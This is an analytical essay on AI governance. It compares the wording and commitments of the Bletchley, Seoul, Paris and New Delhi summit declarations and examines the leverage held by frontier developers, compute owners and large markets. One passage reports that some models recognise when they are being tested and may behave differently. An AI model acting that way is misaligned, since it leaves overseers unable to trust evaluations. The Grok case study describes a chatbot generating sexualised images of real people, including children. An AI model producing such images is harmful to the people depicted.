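A government that signs after publication accepts a text it can no longer influence. It may have sent comments in January, but its late signature is not evidence that it did.

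Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, fewer than half of the United Nations' 193 members. South Africa, Pakistan, Nigeria and Türkiye are not on the list, although Nigeria and Türkiye had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. A country may be absent because it objected, sent no delegation or didn't answer a letter, and the list doesn't show which.

### Counting words

A quick way to compare declarations is to count how often each uses a term. Singh and colleagues do this for "AI safety" and find 15 references in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. The two later documents do mention safety less, but the exact phrase "AI safety" occurs only 4, 7, 2 and 0 times. The published figures match a search for any word that contains "safe". Seoul's 14 includes the document's title and the word "safeguards", and without those the count is 12.

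CEPA claims that the New Delhi text "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". This is correct, and the text does not use "safe" either.

Raw counts tend to be higher in longer documents, and the Bletchley Declaration is much longer than the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). Dividing by length corrects for this. For example, Seoul's 12 uses in about 680 words equal roughly 18 per 1,000 words. The table below excludes titles and lists of endorsers, and its Paris column uses the 7 February version.

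| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 790 | 890 |
| "Safe" and "safety" | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| per 1,000 words | 13 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| "Risk" and "risks" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| per 1,000 words | 16 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| "Secure", "security", "trust" and related words | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| per 1,000 words | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The raw count of the word "safety" declines from the first summit onwards, but its frequency per 1,000 words rises from Bletchley Park to Seoul before falling. Use of "risk" drops by almost two thirds between the first two summits. This difference makes sense given where "safety" occurs in the Seoul text. Four of its 12 uses are in the names of other things, such as the Bletchley Park summit and the companies' pledge, and others refer to institutes and research, as governments by then had staff working on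 safety.

The counts are too small to support much of a conclusion from the difference between 13 and 18. Two more uses in the Paris statement would raise its rate by about a third. The fall to zero in New Delhi is a more reliable finding, because a text of nearly 900 words on AI is unlikely to omit both "risk" and "safe" by accident.

### What counting misses

The bottom rows of the table show that "secure" and "trusted" became more common as "safe" disappeared. (The Bletchley figure leaves out "food security" and "cybersecurity", which are different subjects.) New Delhi did not drop the topic, as a search for "safety" alone would suggest, but the new words are not synonyms for the old one. In ordinary technical use, a secure system resists attackers. A safe system doesn't cause harm, including harm from a model that works as its developer intended or that nobody has attacked. "Trusted"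 describes the attitude of users, who may trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

The New Delhi declaration probably adapts a sentence from the Bletchley Declaration. In the Bletchley text, as published by the UK government, governments "affirm that deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them is "especially urgent". In New Delhi they are "noting that deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later version replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "remains important", and it drops the reference to addressing the risks. CEPA shortens the New Delhi sentence to say that the security aspects themselves, rather than understanding them, "remain important", which makes it sound a little firmer than it is.

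The verbs in a declaration indicate how far governments commit themselves. When a government resolves to do something, it states an intention that others can hold it to later. When it supports or welcomes something, it expresses approval. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something only acknowledges that it exists, without approval or disapproval. Governments "resolve" four times in the Bletchley Declaration and never in the New Delhi one, where they "take note" six times. The word "voluntary" also appears ten times in the New Delhi text, about once every 90 words, and applies to nearly every initiative in it.

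The Bletchley Declaration, however, also gives governments ways to avoid its commitments. They agree to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, and each weakens the commitment it qualifies by letting a government decide for itself when that commitment applies.

A more demanding test is whether a clause states who has to do what, and by when. If any of these is missing, nobody can say later that a government failed to comply. The test is useful for examining each text's most practical clause on research, testing or shared resources.

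At Bletchley Park, governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The "we" in this commitment means all the endorsing governments, so no single one is responsible. The action is vague, because a government could support a network with money, staff or just a speech, and there is no date. The clause in the declaration that most clearly specifies an actor, an action and a date is the last one, where governments look forward to "meeting again in 2024", which they did.

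Seoul's leaders supported participants' efforts "to create or expand AI safety institutes" or similar bodies. This wording is clearer about the action, because anyone can check whether a government has opened an institute or given one more staff. There are eleven participants, few enough to check individually. But the leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts", so a government that had already started could satisfy the clause by continuing. The clause also sets no deadline for governments that had not started.

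The Paris statement has a clause in the past tense: "Founding members have launched a major Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". This sounds the firmest of the four because it reports a completed action, dated to the summit. Its weakness is that the text does not name the founding members. A country could endorse the statement without being one of them, as Italy made clear. Past-tense clauses are often the most reliable parts of a declaration, but they record what some participants had already decided and put no new duty on the rest.

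In the New Delhi declaration, governments "recognize the development of the voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons". In this clause, they do not say who is developing the platform, set a date, or ask anyone to contribute to it, pay for it or use it. A government could therefore endorse the clause and do nothing without breaking a commitment. The only date in the body of the declaration is that of the summit itself, and the declaration is the only one of the four texts that does not mention a later meeting.

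None of the four clauses passes in full. The Seoul clause comes closest, and it is from the text with the fewest endorsers.

This test has limits too. It treats a declaration like a contract, but governments also use declarations to establish vocabulary, give their own officials a mandate or show that a subject belongs on the international agenda. Real decisions can also accompany a vague text. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at Bletchley Park, though no clause in the declaration told them to. The test can show how much of the credit for such decisions belongs to the text.

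### Agreement, or the removal of disagreement?

The Indian government and its sympathisers read the long list of endorsers as a success. News On AIR, the Indian state broadcaster's news service, wrote of a "broad-based global consensus" in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Singh and colleagues make a better argument for this view. They argue that the endorsements show that India balanced differing approaches to AI, and that a Global South country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and have others accept them.

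Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China all endorsed the February 2026 declaration. Few other documents on any technology would probably have won the support of all six at the time. They agreed that more countries should be able to afford AI, that workers need new skills and that AI systems should use less energy. These statements are uncontroversial, but they can still be useful. A government that asks for help with computing power can now point out that the United States and China both recognised the importance of access. At Bletchley Park, that subject got little more than a sentence about developing countries.

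Sceptics see the same list as evidence that the text requires little. CEPA writes that the breadth is "by design" and that the bar is low, because playbooks and guiding principles create no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) likewise found no concrete commitments in it. On this reading, the governments still have all the disagreements they had in Paris, and India found wording that avoids them.

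The four texts give the sceptics some support. The declaration with the highest rate of "safety" has 11 endorsers, and the one with none has 92. But much of this pattern is due to whom each host invited, and the Bletchley Declaration doesn't fit it well. In that declaration, 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya, endorsed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Governments with very different interests were thus able to agree on a substantive description of the danger, but they agreed on very little that any of them would have to do about it. The prospect of obligations, or of language that could lead to them, seems to drive governments away, and a declaration can include a strong warning about risk without either.

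The endorsers' descriptions of the text are the clearest evidence against reading it as a consensus. When one government signs while rejecting global governance and another signs to strengthen it, they have agreed on other things and left governance out. The consensus on access, skills and energy may well be real, at least as an aspiration.

One of the initiatives in the New Delhi declaration is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary and non-binding framework that promotes access to basic AI resources. All 92 endorsers of the declaration took note of the Charter, and Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and organisations endorsed it. India may not have pressed everyone to sign, and some governments may have needed more time. Still, endorsing a voluntary framework is a very small diplomatic step beyond taking note of it, and most of the governments had not taken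 that step.

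## What frontier developers bring: models, compute and knowledge

Most of the governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration can't widen access to AI by themselves, because the leading models and most of the chips belong to companies in a few countries. Frontier developers come to a summit with three things that nearly every government lacks. They decide when to release a model and who may use it. They or their business partners own most of the world's compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. They also know things about their own systems that outsiders usually learn only if the company tells them.

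### Deciding who may use a model

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts, states that 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector, and that private firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release.

A developer keeps this control only while it keeps the model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training) private. Customers of a closed model send their requests to computers run by the developer or its cloud partner, so the developer can refuse a customer or cut one off later. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its leverage when it releases them, because anyone can then download the model, and the developer can't take it back or see how people use it.

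Anthropic showed in April 2026 how much a closed release can matter. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers obtained a similarly capable model.

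All eleven launch partners for Anthropic's Mythos model have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic had discussed the model with American officials, and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it. Politico contacted eight European national cyber agencies and found that only Germany's had begun talks with the company, according to Shopifreaks' newsletter summary, *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, soon asked for all relevant institutions to have access because he feared that restricting it to a select group would distort competition (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)).

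The European Commission tried for weeks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model and failed, its spokesperson told reporters (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). In late May its officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask again, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Days later, people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic would give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, but declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

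For about eight weeks, Anthropic, a private company, decided which banks, software firms and public agencies could use this model to check their own systems. It had a good reason to keep the list short, and a government might have drawn up a similar one. But the European Commission had to ask for access like any other applicant, and none of the agreements governments had signed at four summits helped it.

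The episode also shows that competition and a developer's home government can limit its control. OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model while Anthropic was still refusing. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives. In June, Anthropic's home government barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models. Within those limits, Anthropic still sets the terms of access. In October it introduced three tiers of access to its most capable models for security work, and security teams must apply to join one.

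### Who owns the compute

In the United Nations panel's best-known figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has about 15% and the rest of the world has 10%. In its summary, the panel calls these machines the world's "top 500", and UN News (2026) repeats the phrase, which makes the data sound more complete than they are.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled the figures for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by searching company announcements, existing rankings and other public material for systems built up to early 2025. They included systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time and added up their theoretical top speeds. They estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Their data include about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's. They still consider the national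 shares roughly right because they could check them against other evidence.

The shares show where machines are located, not who owns or uses them. A company in Nairobi, for example, can rent computing power in Virginia. The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The 75% and 15% shares, which are based on fairly precise arithmetic, imply a ratio of five to one. Pilz and colleagues also convert the same machines into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, using the coarser, faster arithmetic that many newer chips support. By that measure, the United States has 850,000 and China has 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

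A newer estimate uses customs records instead of announcements. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Both methods give a similar American share, but China's share is less certain, partly because smuggled chips may make up about a third of its compute.

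Who owns compute probably matters more for influence at a summit than where it is located. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These owners and the frontier developers only partly overlap. Google builds leading models on its own chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An OpenAI executive who discusses data centres with a minister is therefore partly relying on compute that Microsoft, Oracle and others own.

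| Estimate | Result | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | United States 75%, China 15% | Speed of known AI supercomputers, by location | Most of the world's capacity; owners and users |
| Epoch AI, from 2022 to 2026 | United States 72%, China about 10% | AI chips, by the country where they ended up | Owners and users |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Five American companies 71% | AI chips, by owner | Customers who rent them |

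Governments used to own a much larger share of this equipment. Public bodies held about 60% of the computing power in the supercomputer data in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at an American government laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and contained about $7 billion of hardware. A ministry can still rent capacity, but very few ministries could build a machine of that size.

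At summits this ownership appears mostly as investment. In New Delhi, Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in AI in the Global South by 2030. *India's AI Summit*, by the anti-monopoly campaign group Balanced Economy Project, calls such deals "sovereign washing" and argues that governments present them as building national capability while the foreign company keeps most of the value. Like Mozilla's participant, it found little discussion of market power at the summit.

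A host that hopes for data centres has a reason to keep competition policy off the programme, but that doesn't show that India left it off for this reason. India also had money of its own, with Reliance, Adani and other large Indian companies announcing $100 billion for data centres, twice Microsoft's figure. These companies will still depend on foreign suppliers, because Nvidia designs at least 80% of advanced AI chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes a similar share of the most advanced chips.

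### What only the developer knows

According to the United Nations panel, government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Developers also design most of the tests. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo standardised third-party assessment, and concludes that assurance about AI depends largely on "developer goodwill".

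Giving officials an ordinary account with the company would not close this gap. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Researchers are developing methods to look for this in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity. Most governments, including those of rich countries, also lack the staff for such work.

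A few governments know more about frontier models than the rest because they can test them, but this access rests on agreements with the companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American testing body signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate models before release, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The British institute has also tested Mythos.

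Without such an agreement, most European regulators had to decide how worried to be about Mythos largely on the word of Anthropic, the company that built it. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that software makers had already fixed. For many others it published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about a flaw but will let the company prove later that it hasn't altered its account. Withholding the details was sensible, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

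Before the G7 meeting in June 2026, leaders had said they wanted to learn about the latest technology and its possible threats, and OpenAI planned to brief them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). The executives were probably the best-informed people available, but they also had products to sell, and a company can gain both from making a model sound powerful and from making its risks sound manageable.

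### Lunch at Évian

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, is not part of the summit series, but its 2026 meeting gave AI executives an unusually prominent place. They joined the leaders in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June for a working lunch of about 110 minutes on the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026).

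Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended, along with executives from Meta, Salesforce, Mistral AI and the Canadian developer Cohere (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). The list of expected guests also included some smaller firms, such as India's Sarvam AI (Quartz, 2026). President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and President Macron sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff of Salesforce.

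Axios' *New global order* (2026) goes too far in citing the seating as evidence that AI companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states". The executives could not sign a G7 declaration, and days earlier one of the governments at the table had cut off foreign customers' access to Anthropic's best models.

The meeting also had precedents, although Tanner and colleagues call France's invitation unprecedented. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, points out that G7 leaders held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. The heads of AI companies had also met national leaders on the second day of the Bletchley Park summit.

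The best evidence of developers' influence at Évian is what Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards. He said that governments and companies were converging on the idea of a US-led forum where democratic countries would work on AI safety standards. He added that creating such standards could be a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". If governments accept that bargain, a country's access to models will depend partly on whether it joins an arrangement that developers helped to shape, so developers' control over releases will give them influence over the rules.

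So far the evidence for it is one company's account. The other companies did not immediately respond when Axios asked what the group had discussed, and Tanner and colleagues do not list a forum among the summit's results. The Europeans had mixed feelings about their guests. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, describes growing calls in Europe for technological independence from the United States, whose companies sent the best-known guests.

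### A commission of executives and politicians

Two weeks later the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which runs the AI for Good summit, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwandan President Paul Kagame and Benioff co-chair it, and the head of the ITU is permanent vice-chair. The commission has about 44 members and first met in Geneva on 8 July. Unlike the single lunch at Évian, it gives companies a continuing role in a body run by a UN agency.

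The commission includes some chief executives, such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andy Jassy of Amazon, and some heads of state, such as the presidents of Estonia and Iceland. Journalists and researchers often describe it as bringing these two groups together, but Singapore and Nigeria sent ministers, and Anthropic's member is Jack Clark, a co-founder. Many of the companies are not frontier developers. Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* lists Vodafone, FedEx and the ride-hailing company Grab, which mostly use AI rather than develop it. The commission is therefore better evidence of the influence of large companies in general than of the influence of the few that build the leading models.

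The AI for Good Commission has no power to make rules. According to the ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, it will look for practical ways to strengthen trust and support responsible innovation, and will consider how the concentration of compute and data affects AI development. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have people on the commission, so some of the largest owners of compute will help answer that question. A year earlier, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, also from the ITU, warned that decisions in "a handful of boardrooms" could shape AI for the whole world.

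Évian and the commission are nevertheless the strongest evidence against the view that frontier developers have lost influence since Bletchley Park. The risks of the most capable models, which developers most wanted to discuss in 2023, lost space on the summit agenda, but developers' access to heads of government did not shrink and may have grown. Access does not guarantee influence over a text, but a government that invites developers to lunch is unlikely to want them to have less say.

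### The charge of industry capture

Critics attribute these invitations to regulatory capture, in which people who are supposed to regulate an industry in the public interest come to serve the industry instead. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation" at Bletchley Park, in remarks the institute republished. She feared that if companies set the tone, the resulting regulation would entrench them.

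Before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute extended the argument to the whole series. It said that the second day has consistently been for closed meetings between governments and companies, with very few people from civil society, and that voluntary pledges can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. It also said that executives come to the summits but ignore other international meetings on AI, and that India, despite its talk of independence, relies on big technology companies for essential infrastructure. A related article in Tech Policy Press argues that the UN's approach to AI entrenches the concentration its own scientists warn about.

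Critics have seen capture in opposite summit agendas. In 2023 they argued that a focus on distant catastrophes distracted from present harms, and in 2026 that a focus on access and adoption helped companies find customers. This makes it hard to know what an agenda without capture would look like. The critics' best answer is probably that both summits left out binding rules and limits on market power.

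Governments may have wanted the newer agenda anyway. The organisers of the UN's dialogue on AI in July 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The private sector also took part in the dialogue, so companies were apparently not the ones pressing hardest for capacity building, which New Delhi emphasised. However, written submissions show only what groups are willing to say openly.

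Kak's prediction about regulation hasn't come true at the summits either, because they have produced no binding rules. The lack of binding rules suits the companies too, but it isn't the outcome she described.

### Why governments invite the builders

The case for inviting developers rests on what they control. Only the company that trained a model can delay its release, let testers examine its internal workings, or warn governments what its next model may do. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not accept an agreement on testing, it would have to be enforced by law, and few of the governments at a summit have legal power over those companies. The developers also say they can't manage alone. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it asked governments to help assess the risks and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work.

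Frontier developers' models, compute and knowledge are a good reason to include them when governments discuss testing and release, but a much weaker reason to include them on other subjects. Officials don't need Amazon's consent to study the market for computing power, or OpenAI's to decide who should pay when an AI system causes harm. What developers bring also doesn't explain why the meetings have to be closed. Drug regulators get most of their data from manufacturers, but they still decide which trials a manufacturer must run.

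### How to tell capture from consultation

Companies would attend whether they were capturing the process or being consulted, so attendance can't settle the question. Comparing each company's requests with the successive drafts would provide better evidence. If a clause on outside testing disappeared after companies objected and no government had, that would be a strong sign of capture. If the companies' technical corrections were adopted but the clauses they disliked stayed, that would look like consultation. The public drafts for New Delhi begin too late for this comparison.

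Researchers would also have to rule out the governments' own motives. The New Delhi text's omission of governance, for example, may have suited many companies, but it also suited the Trump administration. To separate the two influences, researchers could compare texts that governments negotiated with companies nearby to texts they negotiated largely among themselves. If both kinds are equally weak, the companies are probably not the main cause.

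It also matters whether governments can check what developers tell them. A ministry with its own test results can consult a developer and still disagree with it, but one that relies on the developer's summary may repeat the company's view in good faith. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 meeting of AI policy specialists, where participants complained that they could see little of how the laboratories manage risk internally and generally agreed that independent evaluators were needed in addition to the government institutes. Independent outsiders may be hard to find. Brookings, which published the summary, discloses in it that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors, though their donations are unconditional.

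The clearest sign would be an outcome that went against the companies' interests, such as a delayed release or an outside test they had resisted. Switzerland could make the question easier to answer in 2027 by publishing the companies' submissions alongside each draft of the Geneva declaration.

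## What large markets and deployers bring: users, purchasing and regulation

Frontier developers control the leading models, but they need customers to pay for them. OpenAI ended November 2026 with revenue running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A company that wants to grow can't easily ignore a government that could close a large market to it, or a big customer that could take its business elsewhere. This gives adopting countries and deployers some leverage, meaning the ability to change another party's conduct by granting or withholding something it wants. Companies and governments like to quote user numbers, but these are a poor guide to how much leverage a country or deployer has.

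### How a market can change what a developer does

A government can set conditions on access to its market. It can require companies to assess a product's risks, fine those that break the rules and, as a last resort, order internet providers to block a service. A deploying organisation, such as a bank, can only refuse to use the service.

Data rules work similarly, because AI companies need data to train and run their models. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. An organisation, by contrast, can protect only the data it holds, for example by forbidding a supplier to train on its patient records.

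Governments and organisations that buy AI can use the contract to specify where the supplier stores data, whether auditors may inspect the system, and how much notice the supplier must give before it replaces a model. A single hospital will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms, but a health ministry that buys for every hospital in the country has a better chance of changing them.

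Even a very large buyer can fail to change a developer's terms. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, even with a contract worth up to $200 million at stake. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defence contractors.

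Most organisations probably get the most leverage from being able to choose among suppliers. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models "simply near the front of the pack" are good enough for the great majority of uses, from manufacturing to healthcare, if people build them properly into their work. If so, a hospital that dislikes one developer's terms can switch to a competitor without losing much. It can also run an open-weight model, whose weights are published, on its own computers, where no developer can raise the price or cut off access.

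Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and middle powers, thinks it is risky for countries to rely on open models. He expects that copying the leading developers will get harder as the technology matures, and that governments will restrict the release of the most capable models on security grounds. Newer models also need a lot of computing power each time somebody uses them, so a model that is free to download can still be expensive to run.

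| Channel | What a government can do | What a deploying organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Set conditions, fine companies, block a service | Complain to a regulator |
| Data | Limit how companies collect, store and use personal data | Withhold its own data or restrict its use |
| Purchasing | Buy for the whole public sector and set common terms | Negotiate its own contract |
| Choice of supplier | Fund alternatives or favour them in public purchases | Switch supplier or run an open-weight model |

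Deployers matter more to some developers than to others. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users will use Anthropic's Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic has become one of the largest AI companies, and its growth comes mostly from corporate customers. It may therefore worry more about a few big firms threatening to leave than about a fall in casual users.

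But those firms will usually bargain for what they want themselves, such as lower prices, reliability and confidentiality. A contract between a developer and an advertising agency is unlikely to protect a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an image generator, because neither party loses anything when that happens. Probably only a government would bargain on her behalf.

### When a developer gives way

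Suppose a government tells a developer to change its product or leave the country. Let *R* be the revenue the developer would lose by leaving, *C* the cost of complying in that country, and *P* the cost of other markets asking for the same thing once it has complied. The developer has a financial reason to give way when

*R* > *C* + *P*.

The developer also has to believe the threat. Let *H* be the harm the government wants to stop, and *L* the country's own loss if the service disappears, including what its users, businesses and public services would have to do without. The threat is believable when

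*H* > *L*.

A government's market gives it leverage over a developer only if the developer earns a meaningful amount there and the government could credibly do without the service. Even a government with a very valuable market may have no leverage if everyone knows that its voters would be furious to lose the service.

The number of users in a country can be a misleading measure of its leverage over a developer. In a hypothetical example, country A has 100 million users who bring in $5 each a year, or $500 million in total, while country B has 10 million users who bring in $200 each, or $2 billion. Both governments demand the same change, which would cost the developer $300 million in either country. The developer expects other governments to copy the demand, which would cost it another $400 million. It would leave country A rather than pay the combined $700 million, but it would pay that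 to stay in country B.

If the developer expected no other government to copy the demand, the cost would be only $300 million and it would give way in both countries. A developer may therefore fight a cheap request from a small country because it fears the precedent. But if several large markets have already demanded the same change, the developer has to make it anyway. Agreeing to the small country's request then costs almost nothing extra, and the country gets what it wanted without having had much influence.

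The model leaves out a lot, including the difference between revenue and profit. Free users cost money to serve, so a developer might save money in the short run by leaving a country where few people pay. It might also stay at a loss because it expects more of them to pay later. It has options between complying and leaving, such as removing one feature, delaying a release or offering a separate local version. Governments have intermediate options too, especially fines.

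Companies also care about things other than money. The model can explain why Anthropic was willing to lose the Defense Department contract, which was a small part of its business, but it can't by itself explain why the company kept to its position when the threat grew. Anthropic may have worried about its staff and other customers, or it may have meant what it said about the two uses.

### India has many users but brings in little revenue so far

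India looks like a very strong market by number of users. During the New Delhi summit, OpenAI (2026) announced that the country had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. Sam Altman ranked India second to the United States that week, according to Fortune's *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit* (2026). OpenAI's India head told the Economic Times that by November India was first and its weekly users had doubled since January.

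OpenAI has not published a new total. If the January figure was close to the February one, India would now have roughly 200 million weekly users, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) rightly warns that nobody can calculate a reliable number without the January baseline. OpenAI also has not disclosed how many Indian users pay, and its India head called turning users into subscribers a challenge.

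India accounts for nearly 20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but only about 1% of their in-app purchase revenue, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. On those figures, a download in India brings in about a twenty-fifth of what a download elsewhere does. This is partly because Indians spend little on apps of any kind. TechRepublic's *India’s App Boom Has a Revenue Problem* gives about $0.03 of revenue per download for all apps in India, compared with more than $0.20 in Southeast Asia and Latin America. The United States, by contrast, had 10.3% of ChatGPT's installations but over 38% of its revenue, according to 2025 figures in Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs*.

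Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what it earns in India, but app market data gives a rough upper limit for part of it. In the second quarter of 2026, all non-game apps in India took in nearly $240 million from in-app purchases, according to Business Standard's *AI, entertainment push app revenue to record $345 mn in Q2* (2026). Even if ChatGPT had earned all of that, it would amount to less than $1 billion a year, or under 2% of OpenAI's revenue. The true share from app purchases must be far smaller, because the total also includes video, dating, shopping and other apps. This limit excludes business contracts, advertising and web subscriptions.

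OpenAI has kept its Indian revenue low on purpose. From 4 November 2025 it gave Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, which renews at 399 rupees (a little over four dollars) a month, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Ten million subscribers at this price would bring in roughly $500 million a year, about 1% of OpenAI's current revenue. In August the company announced advertisements for adults in India on the Free and Go plans, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, so it will soon earn some revenue from users who never subscribe.

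No company gives away a year of its product to that many people unless it expects to earn a lot from them later. India's leverage over OpenAI therefore comes mainly from expected revenue, which makes it greater than current sales suggest but also less certain. The first free years ended only last month, and if most people cancel, OpenAI will have less reason to make expensive concessions to keep its Indian users.

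India may have more leverage over Anthropic than over OpenAI, although Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT. According to Fortune, Anthropic announced in February that its annualised revenue in India, its second-largest market, had doubled since October 2025. Since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, an Indian software company could be worth more to it than thousands of students are to OpenAI.

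The government's threats would also be believable only if India could do without the service. Losing ChatGPT would annoy a very large number of voters, but most people could quickly find a substitute because Google and Perplexity have been making free offers in India too. India could therefore credibly threaten one company. Passing a strict rule that every developer disliked would mean threatening all of them at once, which would be less credible.

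So far, the clearest effects of India's size are commercial. Vijaye Raji, who runs OpenAI's applications business, says the country is shaping how the company builds its products, and mentions new Hindi voices (Business Standard, *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji*, 2026). This change in the company's conduct may help more Indians than any clause in the New Delhi Declaration. But OpenAI made it to attract customers, so it doesn't show that the Indian government could get the company to do something it would rather not do.

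### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

A better test is a case where governments asked for something and threatened a loss. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

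| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early January | Malaysia's regulator sends notices to X and xAI; Grok limits its image tools to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok; the Philippines follows later |
| 12 January | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, announces an investigation |
| 14 January | X announces limits on editing pictures of real people, for all users |
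| By 26 January | Malaysia and the Philippines restore access |
| Late January | The EU announces an investigation |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces that it will restore access, with conditions |

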